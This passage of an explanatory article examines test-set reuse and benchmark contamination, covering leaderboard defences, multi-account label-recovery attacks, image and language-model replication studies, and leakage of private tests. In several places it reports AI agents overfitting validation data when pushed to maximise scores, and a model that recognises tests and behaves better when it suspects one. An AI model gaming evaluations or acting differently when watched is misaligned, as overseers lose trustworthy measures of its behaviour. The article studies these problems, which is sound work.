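of the lowest true error among the classifiers submitted so far. The number of submissions is inside the logarithm again, so making many more of them does little harm. The Ladder achieves this by not trying to score every classifier accurately. Other researchers had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers.

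The guarantee is too weak to settle close contests. For 200 submissions to a test with 100,000 items, Blum and Hardt's full formula guarantees that the displayed error is within about 8 points of the true error, even with the best choice of step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that accuracy to within 10 points requires about 1,000 items, and to within one point, a million. Zheng notes that no known attack does as much damage as this bound allows, so the Ladder may work better than has been proved.

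The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments. Under the majority-vote attack, its scores differed from the true scores by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt also used it to recalculate the leaderboards for 1,785 real submissions to the Photo Quality Prediction competition. The rankings almost matched Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant.

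The version used in these experiments chooses its own step size. It requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. Zheng found a way to beat this version on a test with two possible labels. The attacker starts with a list of half 1s and half 0s, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission. The new list differs from the previous best on only two items, so the required improvement falls to about 1.4 items. A swap that corrects both labels gains two items and changes the displayed score, which tells the attacker that both new labels are right.

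Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the guaranteed error by adding random noise to the comparison and to the displayed score. The error of this "Shaky Ladder" is of order n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original, again ignoring logarithms. For 100,000 items, this is about 1 point instead of 2.2. Hardt also showed that a leaderboard can improve on the original rate only if the scores it displays do not have to stay very close to the measured ones.

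A developer can get much of the Ladder's benefit by ignoring small changes in a model's test score. Blum and Hardt note that researchers who only check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best are in effect running the algorithm themselves. They suggest this is one reason reusing a test set sometimes does little harm.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a more general method. "Holdout" is another name for data kept back for testing. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the developer has the training data and asks questions about the holdout, such as how accurate a model is on it. The algorithm calculates the model's accuracy on both sets and answers as follows:

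- If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and takes one off a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold also includes some random noise. With a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 50, a developer whose model scores 82% in training and 80% on the holdout would receive the answer 82% and learn only that the two figures are close. If the model scored 91% in training and 80% on the holdout, the answer might be 80.3%, and the budget would fall to 49.

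The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. It requires that changing a single record have very little effect on the published result. Here the records are test items, and if the results hardly depend on any one item, a developer cannot use them to tune a model to particular items.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, n, as long as the number that use some of the budget grows more slowly than n². If every question uses some, the limit is roughly quadratic. *The Generic Holdout* compares this with ordinary adaptive use, where the number of questions a dataset can support grows only in proportion to its size.

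The guaranteed accuracy again requires very large datasets. Suppose a developer asks 200 questions with a budget of one, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the answers are within 10 points of the truth. Under the theorem's constants, the evaluator would need about 1.5 million holdout items. This figure overstates what the method needs, because Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over the tightest ones.

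Another difficulty is that modern image classifiers often score far higher on their training images than on new ones, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The proof also works with another estimate in place of the training accuracy. ImageNet's organisers could have used accuracy on the public validation images, and the budget would then have fallen mainly when a team had tuned its program too closely to those images.

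Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, that returns only yes or no. A developer might ask whether a model's accuracy on the holdout is at least 80%. If most models pass as expected, a short list of the failures is enough to reconstruct all the yes-or-no responses. As with the Ladder, a short record means the developer has learned little about the hidden items.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, applied this idea to AI agents that carry out machine-learning research and adjust their models in response to validation scores. The agents' successful strategies were mostly simple, which helps explain why they did not overfit much. But when the researchers gave the agents access to individual validation items and told them to maximise the score aggressively, the agents found strategies that worked on the validation set but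 did not work without access to it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by returning only an overall score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines the related problem of agents that repeatedly improve themselves against the same benchmark.

### What multiple accounts do to these defences

Most of these protections depend on the evaluator knowing which submissions come from the same developer. Extra accounts weaken them in different ways.

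| Defence | Effect of extra accounts |
|---|---|
| Submission limit | The allowance multiplies: 30 accounts at two submissions a week give 60 |
| Rounded scores | Each score is as coarse as before, but the developer can collect more of them |
| Private test set | Private scores stay hidden until the end, but the developer can enter more candidates and keep the best |
| Ladder | Each account starts with no previous best, so the developer receives more scores |
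| Reusable holdout | Each account brings a new budget, unless all accounts share one |

Zheng calculated that the Ladder's error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a developer has, so 30 accounts make it about three times as large. A developer who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, and the Ladder then works no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

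Hiding the scores and showing only the exact ranking does not protect the answers either. Zheng shows that when each item has one of two possible labels, an attacker with two accounts can find every answer. The attacker submits a random list of labels from one account, changes one label, and submits the new list from the other. Whichever account ranks higher has the right label for that item. The attacker then changes another label in the better list and submits it from the lower-ranked account. If that account moves ahead, the change was correct. If not, the attacker reverses it. After trying each label once, the attacker has a perfect score.

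Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that does not rely on identifying developers. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A new submission must beat the current holder of a place by the required step, whichever account it comes from. This avoids giving each new account a fresh start, but a developer with a small but real improvement may receive no score.

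An evaluator that uses the reusable holdout can make all accounts share one budget. Developers then can't get extra answers by opening more accounts, but a single developer could use up the budget for everyone.

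## Whether public tests have inflated scores

Repeated submissions can, in theory, push a score far above a model's true accuracy. Researchers can check whether this has happened in ordinary research by building a second test of the same kind, with items no developer has seen, and running existing models on it. A model that has overfitted to the old test should score lower on the new one. But every model will also score lower if the new items are harder, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

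Researchers have found that repeatedly using the same test set to guide changes to a model caused little overfitting in image classifiers and Kaggle entries. But language models may have been trained on the test answers, and some of their scores on public tests have been too high.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten categories, and many researchers had tuned models on it because training them takes little compute. The new ImageNet set was modeled on the public validation set instead of the withheld test set, because most papers reported validation scores.

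The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the old ones, and two graduate students labelled them. The new ImageNet photographs came from Flickr and dated from about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked them, using instructions based on the original ones. The finished sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

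Recht and colleagues then tested models from about a decade of research. All of them did worse on the new images. The table gives the share of images on which a model's first guess was right.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
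| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ran existing models on them. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They equate the ImageNet loss to roughly five years of progress.

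They split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

R_S − R_S′ = (R_S − R_D) + (R_D − R_D′) + (R_D′ − R_S′)

R_S and R_S′ are the measured errors on the old and new test sets, and R_D and R_D′ are the true errors for images like the old and new ones. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test set, and the middle one measures how much harder the new kind of image is. The last bracket is sampling error in the new set, which is unlikely to exceed one percentage point with 10,000 images, so chance cannot explain an 11-point drop.

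Two scores from one model cannot separate overfitting from harder images, but the pattern across many models can help. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old images, the latest models would have overfitted most and should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Straight lines fitted to their results give:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
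- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy that researchers had gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was about 1.7 points. The rankings also barely changed. The best model on the old ImageNet images ranked third on the new ones, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

### Evidence that the new images were harder

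Recht and colleagues show with a simple model how a harder test could produce this pattern. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, old and new accuracy are related by

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, u is 1 and v is a fixed negative number.

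A value of −0.34 for v fits the ImageNet results well. It predicts new accuracies of 72.9% for the best model (actual 72.2%), 43.0% for AlexNet (actual 44.0%) and 23.5% for Fisher vectors (actual 24.1%). The results are also consistent with a little overfitting. If the best model had shifted only as far as AlexNet did, it would have scored about 73.7%, which is 1.5 points higher than its actual score and only slightly more than sampling error could explain.

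Recht and colleagues also tested the effect of image selection directly. For each photograph, they measured the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. They then built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the old images |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
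| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it. If overfitting had caused the whole drop, models should have done worse on any new images, even easy ones.

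The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's 0.73, so by this measure the matched set should not have been harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found the likely reason in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The Flickr pool also contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet did, so a photograph with a high measured frequency was often less clear than the figure suggested. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

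Recht and colleagues concluded that harder images were the leading explanation, but they did not rule out every kind of overfitting. If reusing the old images had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the ranking and the fitted lines would look much the same. Detecting such uniform inflation would require a new test set that differs from the old one only by chance, such as one made by splitting a larger collection at random and withholding half.

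ImageNet's withheld test set differs from its public validation set only by a random split, so scoring the same models on both would show roughly how much public use of the validation images has inflated their scores. The estimate would be imperfect because researchers have also learned a little about the test labels from the evaluation server.

### Kaggle competitions and SQuAD

Every entry in a Kaggle competition has both a public and a private score, so overfitting can be studied without recreating an old dataset. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared these scores across more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The result held for different kinds of data, models and scoring rules.

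This is strong evidence about repeated submissions, but Kaggle entrants know that the private score decides the prizes, so they risk losing if they tune to the public score. Most researchers lack this reason for restraint. Those who report accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, for example, are not then scored on a private set.

Some entrants overfit anyway. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson that drew close to 2,000 participants. One team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results.

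*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores and presents them as examples of overfitting. The plots show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are, because they include only the worst cases. A gap can also arise because the private items are harder than the public ones or differ from them in other ways.

Small private sets make such checks inconclusive. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for programs that rank documents by how well they match a search query. The program that led on the public queries came third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the scoring rule. But there were only 45 private queries and 5,793 public ones, so sampling error was about 11 times as large on the private set. The leader could have dropped a few places by chance.

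Another replication used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its Stanford organisers ran entrants' software on a hidden test set. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new test set from other Wikipedia passages and found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, despite several years of heavy use of the original test set.

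They also built test sets from other kinds of text. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people did about as well as before. The models coped badly with unfamiliar writing, but the drops are not evidence that their Wikipedia scores were too high, because the same models kept their scores on new Wikipedia passages.

### Why reuse did so little harm

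One explanation is that researchers' models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of the 50,000 validation images. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 37.5% of the images, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.27 points. If they share most of their errors, so that exactly one is right on only 10% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.14 points. A researcher who picks the better score then gains about half as much from luck.

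Having many categories also limits how much repeated submissions can inflate scores. When items have two possible labels, k submissions to a test of n items can create a bias of order √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* proves that with m labels the bias is at most of order √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 submissions to a test of 50,000 items, the bias could be about 14 percentage points with two labels, but only about 2 with 1,000 labels.

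Neither explanation is complete. Extra categories protect much less against a developer who already has two good models. Many Kaggle competitions have only two classes, yet Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in the competitions they studied.

A test set may resist overfitting because researchers ignore small gains, as Blum and Hardt suggested, or because standard training methods produce only a narrow range of models. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring either explanation, though the networks they tested did share many errors on CIFAR-10.

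### Why language models are different

All these explanations assume that a developer learns about the answers only through scores, which contain little information about them. A thousand exact scores on 50,000 images carry at most about 16,000 bits, while the full answer key, which assigns each image one of 1,000 categories, takes about 500,000. The ImageNet researchers also trained mostly on a fixed set of images that did not include the test images.

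Training a language model on a web page that lists a test's questions and answers exposes it to all the answers at once, without any submissions to the test. Similarity between models does not protect against this, because several developers may have trained on copies of the same page.

Contamination does not always inflate a score, because a model that saw a question in training might have answered it correctly anyway. Measuring inflation requires knowing how the model would have done on questions it had not seen.

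### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an arithmetic test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores were inflated on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, commissioned a new set of problems called GSM1k and kept it private.

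The team took care to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. Writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones needing the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. The team then removed another 170, leaving 1,205, so that the answers in the two sets would be similar in size, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

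Several checks suggested that the match was good:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which Zhang and colleagues treated as uncontaminated by GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

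The third check is especially useful because these two models should have lost accuracy too if the new problems had been harder for language models in some way that people did not notice. But they solved few problems, so their scores could not have revealed a small difference.

The most affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on the public GSM8k. For a model scoring around 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model but is very unlikely to explain a drop of 8. The pattern within model families is more informative. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models scored higher on GSM8k, whatever its size. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k.

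Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation by calculating the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps between their scores on the two tests, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This supports contamination as a cause but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Developers may also have trained some models on problems written to imitate GSM8k, which would raise the public score even if no test item was copied.

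The best models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Their developers might have filtered the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models might have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's smaller models showed a gap and Mistral Large did not. Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only its largest model.

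Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. GSM1k shows real but limited inflation in some models of 2024. It is weak evidence about current models on harder tests, where remembering solutions could raise scores much more.

### Signs of recall in newer models

A more recent example is MLE-Bench, a set of old Kaggle competitions that AI agents enter by building machine-learning models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares four models on 30 of the competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 won a medal in 52.0% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.7%, GPT-5.4 in 18.6% and Meta's Muse Spark in 15.8%.

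Meta's staff read the records of these attempts and found that Claude and Gemini seemed in some cases to recall winning solutions. Keeping Kaggle's private labels secret could not prevent this, because people publicly discuss successful methods after a competition ends. Meta had removed the benchmark's competitions from some of Muse Spark's training data. Without results on new competitions, nobody can tell how much of the other models' lead came from recall. Meta also has an obvious interest in how its own model compares.

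Some evaluators avoid old questions altogether. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models on text published shortly before the test. They collected 7,000 samples in July 2026, from news and fiction to scientific papers and computer code, and measured how well each model predicted the next word or part of a word. They expressed the result as a compression rate:

compression rate = 100 × (bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions) / (8 × bytes in the original text)

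A lower compression rate means better predictions. Averaged over 14 kinds of text, the rate was 6.00% for Gemma-4-31B and 8.62% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base. Models that compressed technical text well also tended to score highly on MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Memorised MMLU answers would not help a model predict new scientific papers, so contamination alone does not explain the MMLU ranking. But because the two measures use different scales, comparing them cannot show whether MMLU scores are too high.

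Another approach compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. Tan and colleagues cite a study of this kind that found signs of contamination in code and mathematics tests. The method works only if the later questions are as hard as the earlier ones.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark published the year before, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. A model's solution must pass the tests that came with the original fix and older tests that check whether anything else has broken. Developers soon used the benchmark as a standard measure of programming ability.

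By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

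- In 49 problems the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26 problems the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- The other seven had assorted faults.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed only these problems would score 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the best result at the time. The true ceiling could be lower, because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems.

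OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem from the web framework Django required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had added a parameter with that name. Signs like this prompted OpenAI to test three leading models for contamination, and all three had memorized parts of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

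The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a detail missing from the description, remembering the original fix may be the easiest way to pass. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve a problem they had seen in training because they could recall the missing detail. As scores approached the ceiling, further gains depended increasingly on such problems.

OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised scores overall. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible problems from memory, those problems added 6.2 points to its score. Recall may also have helped with ordinary problems, while faulty tests lowered scores by rejecting good solutions. An 80% score could therefore overstate or understate programming ability. The questioning showed that models remembered some problems, but not how many they would have failed without that memory.

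The independent research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The company had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, models passed many of the broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. Others required details that the task did not state, which a model might have guessed or remembered. OpenAI did not say how much either problem contributed to the rise.

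### Muse Spark on public and internal tests

A model can also recognise a test without knowing its answers. Meta checked for this by having a language model read Muse Spark's written reasoning and flag any sign that Muse Spark suspected it was being tested. The tests measured behaviour, such as whether the model deceives users or follows instructions in the right order of priority. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be a less reliable guide to how it behaves with real users.

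Suspicion appeared in 17.6% of Muse Spark's samples on public benchmarks and 1.0% on Meta's internal tests. The same report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%. Rates on the public tests ranged from 6.8% to 35.8%, while the highest on an internal test was 2.2%. The 17.6% and 1.0% averages give each test equal weight, and two versions of DeceptionBench raise the public average. Counting every sample equally gives 9.9% and 1.2%, still a large gap.

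Meta offers two explanations for why Muse Spark was more suspicious of the public tests than of the internal scenarios. The model may have learned about the public tests from discussions of them in its training data, or the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic. Meta did not distinguish between these explanations, but it could do so by writing new scenarios in the style of a public benchmark and keeping them private. If Muse Spark were as suspicious of those as of the public tests, style would be the more likely cause.

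Suspicion seems to have had little effect on the scores. Behaviour differed significantly between suspicious and other samples on three tests, all public, and the suspicious samples looked better on each. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, Muse Spark correctly declined in 82% of suspicious samples and 57% of the others. But it was suspicious in only 8.5% of samples, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about 2 points.

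The true effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It could also be smaller, because some questions may both make the right answer more obvious and look more like a test. Suspicion and good behaviour would then occur together without one causing the other.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) shows a similar contrast for the next version. The suspicion rate was 0.8% on Meta's internal test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. On three published tests, the rate was 6.5%, 29.1% and 75.0%.

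The highest rate came from Agentic Misalignment, a simulated office in which a model can protect its goals or avoid replacement only by doing harm. Such an artificial scenario might arouse suspicion even if nobody had published it. Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions in 0.3% of the samples where it was suspicious and 4.1% of the others. The previous version did so in 47.7% of all samples, so suspicion explains little of the improvement.

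### Telling inflation from a harder test

The best evidence comes from a control, meaning a model or person that cannot have benefited from the public items. If the control also does worse on the new items, those items are probably harder. If only the suspect models do worse, their old scores were probably inflated. GSM1k used human solvers and two older language models as controls. The ImageNet study had no model that was clearly free of overfitting, so Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones and varied how they chose the images.

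A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, but the recitation does not show how much that exposure raised the model's score. Measuring the increase requires equally hard items that the model has not seen, and OpenAI had none for SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Main finding | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | All models did worse on new images, and newer ones lost no more than older ones | Mostly harder images |
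| Kaggle | Public and private scores mostly agreed | Little overfitting, with exceptions |
| SQuAD | No overfitting on new Wikipedia passages, large drops on Reddit and Amazon text | Weakness on unfamiliar text |
| GSM8k | Some model families lost up to 8 points on new problems, and the controls did not | Inflated scores for those families |
| SWE-bench Verified | Models recited fixes, and many tests were faulty | Contamination, with an unknown effect on scores |
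| Muse Spark behaviour tests | Much more suspicion on public tests | Recognition of tests, with a small measured effect on scores |

A stable ranking is weaker evidence against inflated scores for language models than it was for image classifiers. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that contamination can inflate scores without reordering a leaderboard, which could happen if every developer trained on the same leaked answers.

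New test items help only if their content is new. Tan and colleagues warn that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test, since a new page can repeat old material. Items also stop being new once they are public. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and a model trained on the published problems could no longer be compared fairly on the two sets.

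## Sending hidden questions to a model on its developer's servers

ImageNet's organisers could hand out their test photographs because labelling all 100,000 would have taken one person more than 40 weeks. A test for language models may have only a few hundred questions, and a developer that has them may be able to work out the answers in days. Many evaluators therefore keep the questions secret as well as the answers. But the developers of the strongest models rarely share the weights, so the evaluator has to send its questions through the developer's API, which lets the developer keep them.

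Some descriptions of private tests overlook that a developer could keep the questions sent to its servers and train its next model on them. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work such as law and banking, says in *About Vals* that its private test sets are a way to prevent training to the test. The description of a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, calls contamination "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the test. Both claims can hold for the first model an evaluator tests, but not necessarily for the same developer's next model.

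Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare the problem with the SAT, the American university entrance test. Students remember little of the test and are unlikely to share it widely, but a developer's server can store the full text of every question.

### From the evaluator's computer to a training set

Suppose an evaluator has written a logic puzzle and uses it to test a model through an API.

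1. The evaluator's program sends the puzzle to the developer's server, with the model's name and settings such as how long it may reason. The answer stays on the evaluator's computer.
2. The model reads the puzzle as ordinary text and writes a reply, which the server sends back.
3. The server may store the puzzle and the reply in a log. Developers use logs to find faults and detect misuse.
4. The evaluator compares the reply with the correct answer and publishes a score.
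5. Months later, the developer gathers training data for its next model. If it trains on customers' prompts, the puzzle may be among them, with an answer that a person or another model has supplied.
6. The evaluator tests the new model on the same puzzle.

An automatic process could select a hidden question for training along with millions of other prompts, and outsiders could rarely tell because they don't see the developer's logs or training data.

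Companies other than the model's developer may also receive the hidden questions. Some evaluators use language models to grade written answers, and may have to send the grader both the question and the correct answer. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on private material in 30 languages. In one task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and a panel of models from three providers compares the result with the original. Unless the evaluator runs the panel's models on its own machines, their providers receive the private sentences.

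### What a developer gains from questions and from answers

A developer that has the questions but not the answers learns which subjects and formats the test covers. It can write thousands of similar questions with answers and train its next model on them. To train on the test questions themselves, it first has to work out the answers, as with ImageNet's withheld labels.

Withholding only the answers protects a test better when the questions are hard to answer. If a person can solve a puzzle in ten minutes, one employee could solve 120 of them in 20 hours. Questions that would take a specialist a week are safer, but the developer may soon have a model that can answer them, so the protection weakens as models improve.

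A developer with both the questions and the answers can train on them, which may raise the score without making the model better at anything else. The developer can also score every version of a model in private, so the evaluator can no longer limit adaptive reuse of the test by capping submissions.

Interactive tests can reveal answers even if the evaluator never sends them. In ARC-AGI-3, a test described below, a model plays short games without being told the rules or the goal. The evaluator's program returns a new screen after each move, so a log of a successful run contains a working solution.

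A leak can be too small to notice. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a 120-task test, and its developer then trains it on the answers to 12 tasks picked at random. The model would already have solved about seven of them, so the leak adds about five correct answers, or 4 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of a 60% score on 120 tasks, which is about 4.5 points.

### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private tasks

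ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning. Each task in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, is a visual puzzle that the model must answer with a grid. ARC Prize divides the tasks into sets according to who may see them. It added a semi-private set when it opened a leaderboard for systems outside its prize contest, as its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes.

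eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives the sizes of the ARC-AGI-2 sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who receives the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone | Learning the format |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests, and comparison with hidden scores |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize and the companies whose APIs it uses | Verified scores, and running standings in the Kaggle contest |
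| Private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Final ranking in the Kaggle contest |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counts only 400 public training tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1. It gives the same sizes for the two hidden sets and describes the private one as "theoretically free from leakage".

Anyone can test a model on the public tasks and publish the score, but ARC Prize decides which models to test on the semi-private set. To qualify, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month. The theory is that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to make its models generally useful instead of good at one test. This requirement is weak protection, because a large company may also gain the most from a record score.

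ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the hidden tasks. It turns off web search because a model could copy a task into a search query. It also tells providers not to expect repeated tests to guide their development. It calls the set "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

### How a score becomes verified

For commercial models, ARC Prize runs the test itself and reports the result of a single run. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, although its runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000 each. Some developers use these scores in their own reports. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) takes its ARC-AGI-2 results from ARC Prize's leaderboard and says they come from the semi-private set. Google calculated many of the report's other scores itself.

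Independent researchers can submit systems built on top of existing models, and ARC Prize verifies a few exceptional ones. The researchers must publish all the code needed to run their system and supply a program, called a notebook, that runs on Kaggle's website and finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize checks that the code does not record the tasks or send them to an unknown API. It then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the notebook.

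ARC Prize accepts the new score only if it is within 10 percentage points of the system's score on the public tasks for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. A system that has memorised public answers should fail this check.

### Making the sets equally hard

This check depends on knowing how the two sets compare in difficulty. eWeek says the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets are "calibrated", meaning their tasks are independent and come from the same distribution, so a system should score about the same on each. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Tasks that people find equally hard may still differ in difficulty for models.

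Only ARC-AGI-2 has public and semi-private sets of nearly equal difficulty. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3, which is partly why the allowed differences vary.

The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system's expected score is 60% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points, so more than half the time, chance alone would put the two scores more than 3 points apart. This calculation treats each set as a separate random sample, so it overstates the problem if ARC Prize matched the sets closely.

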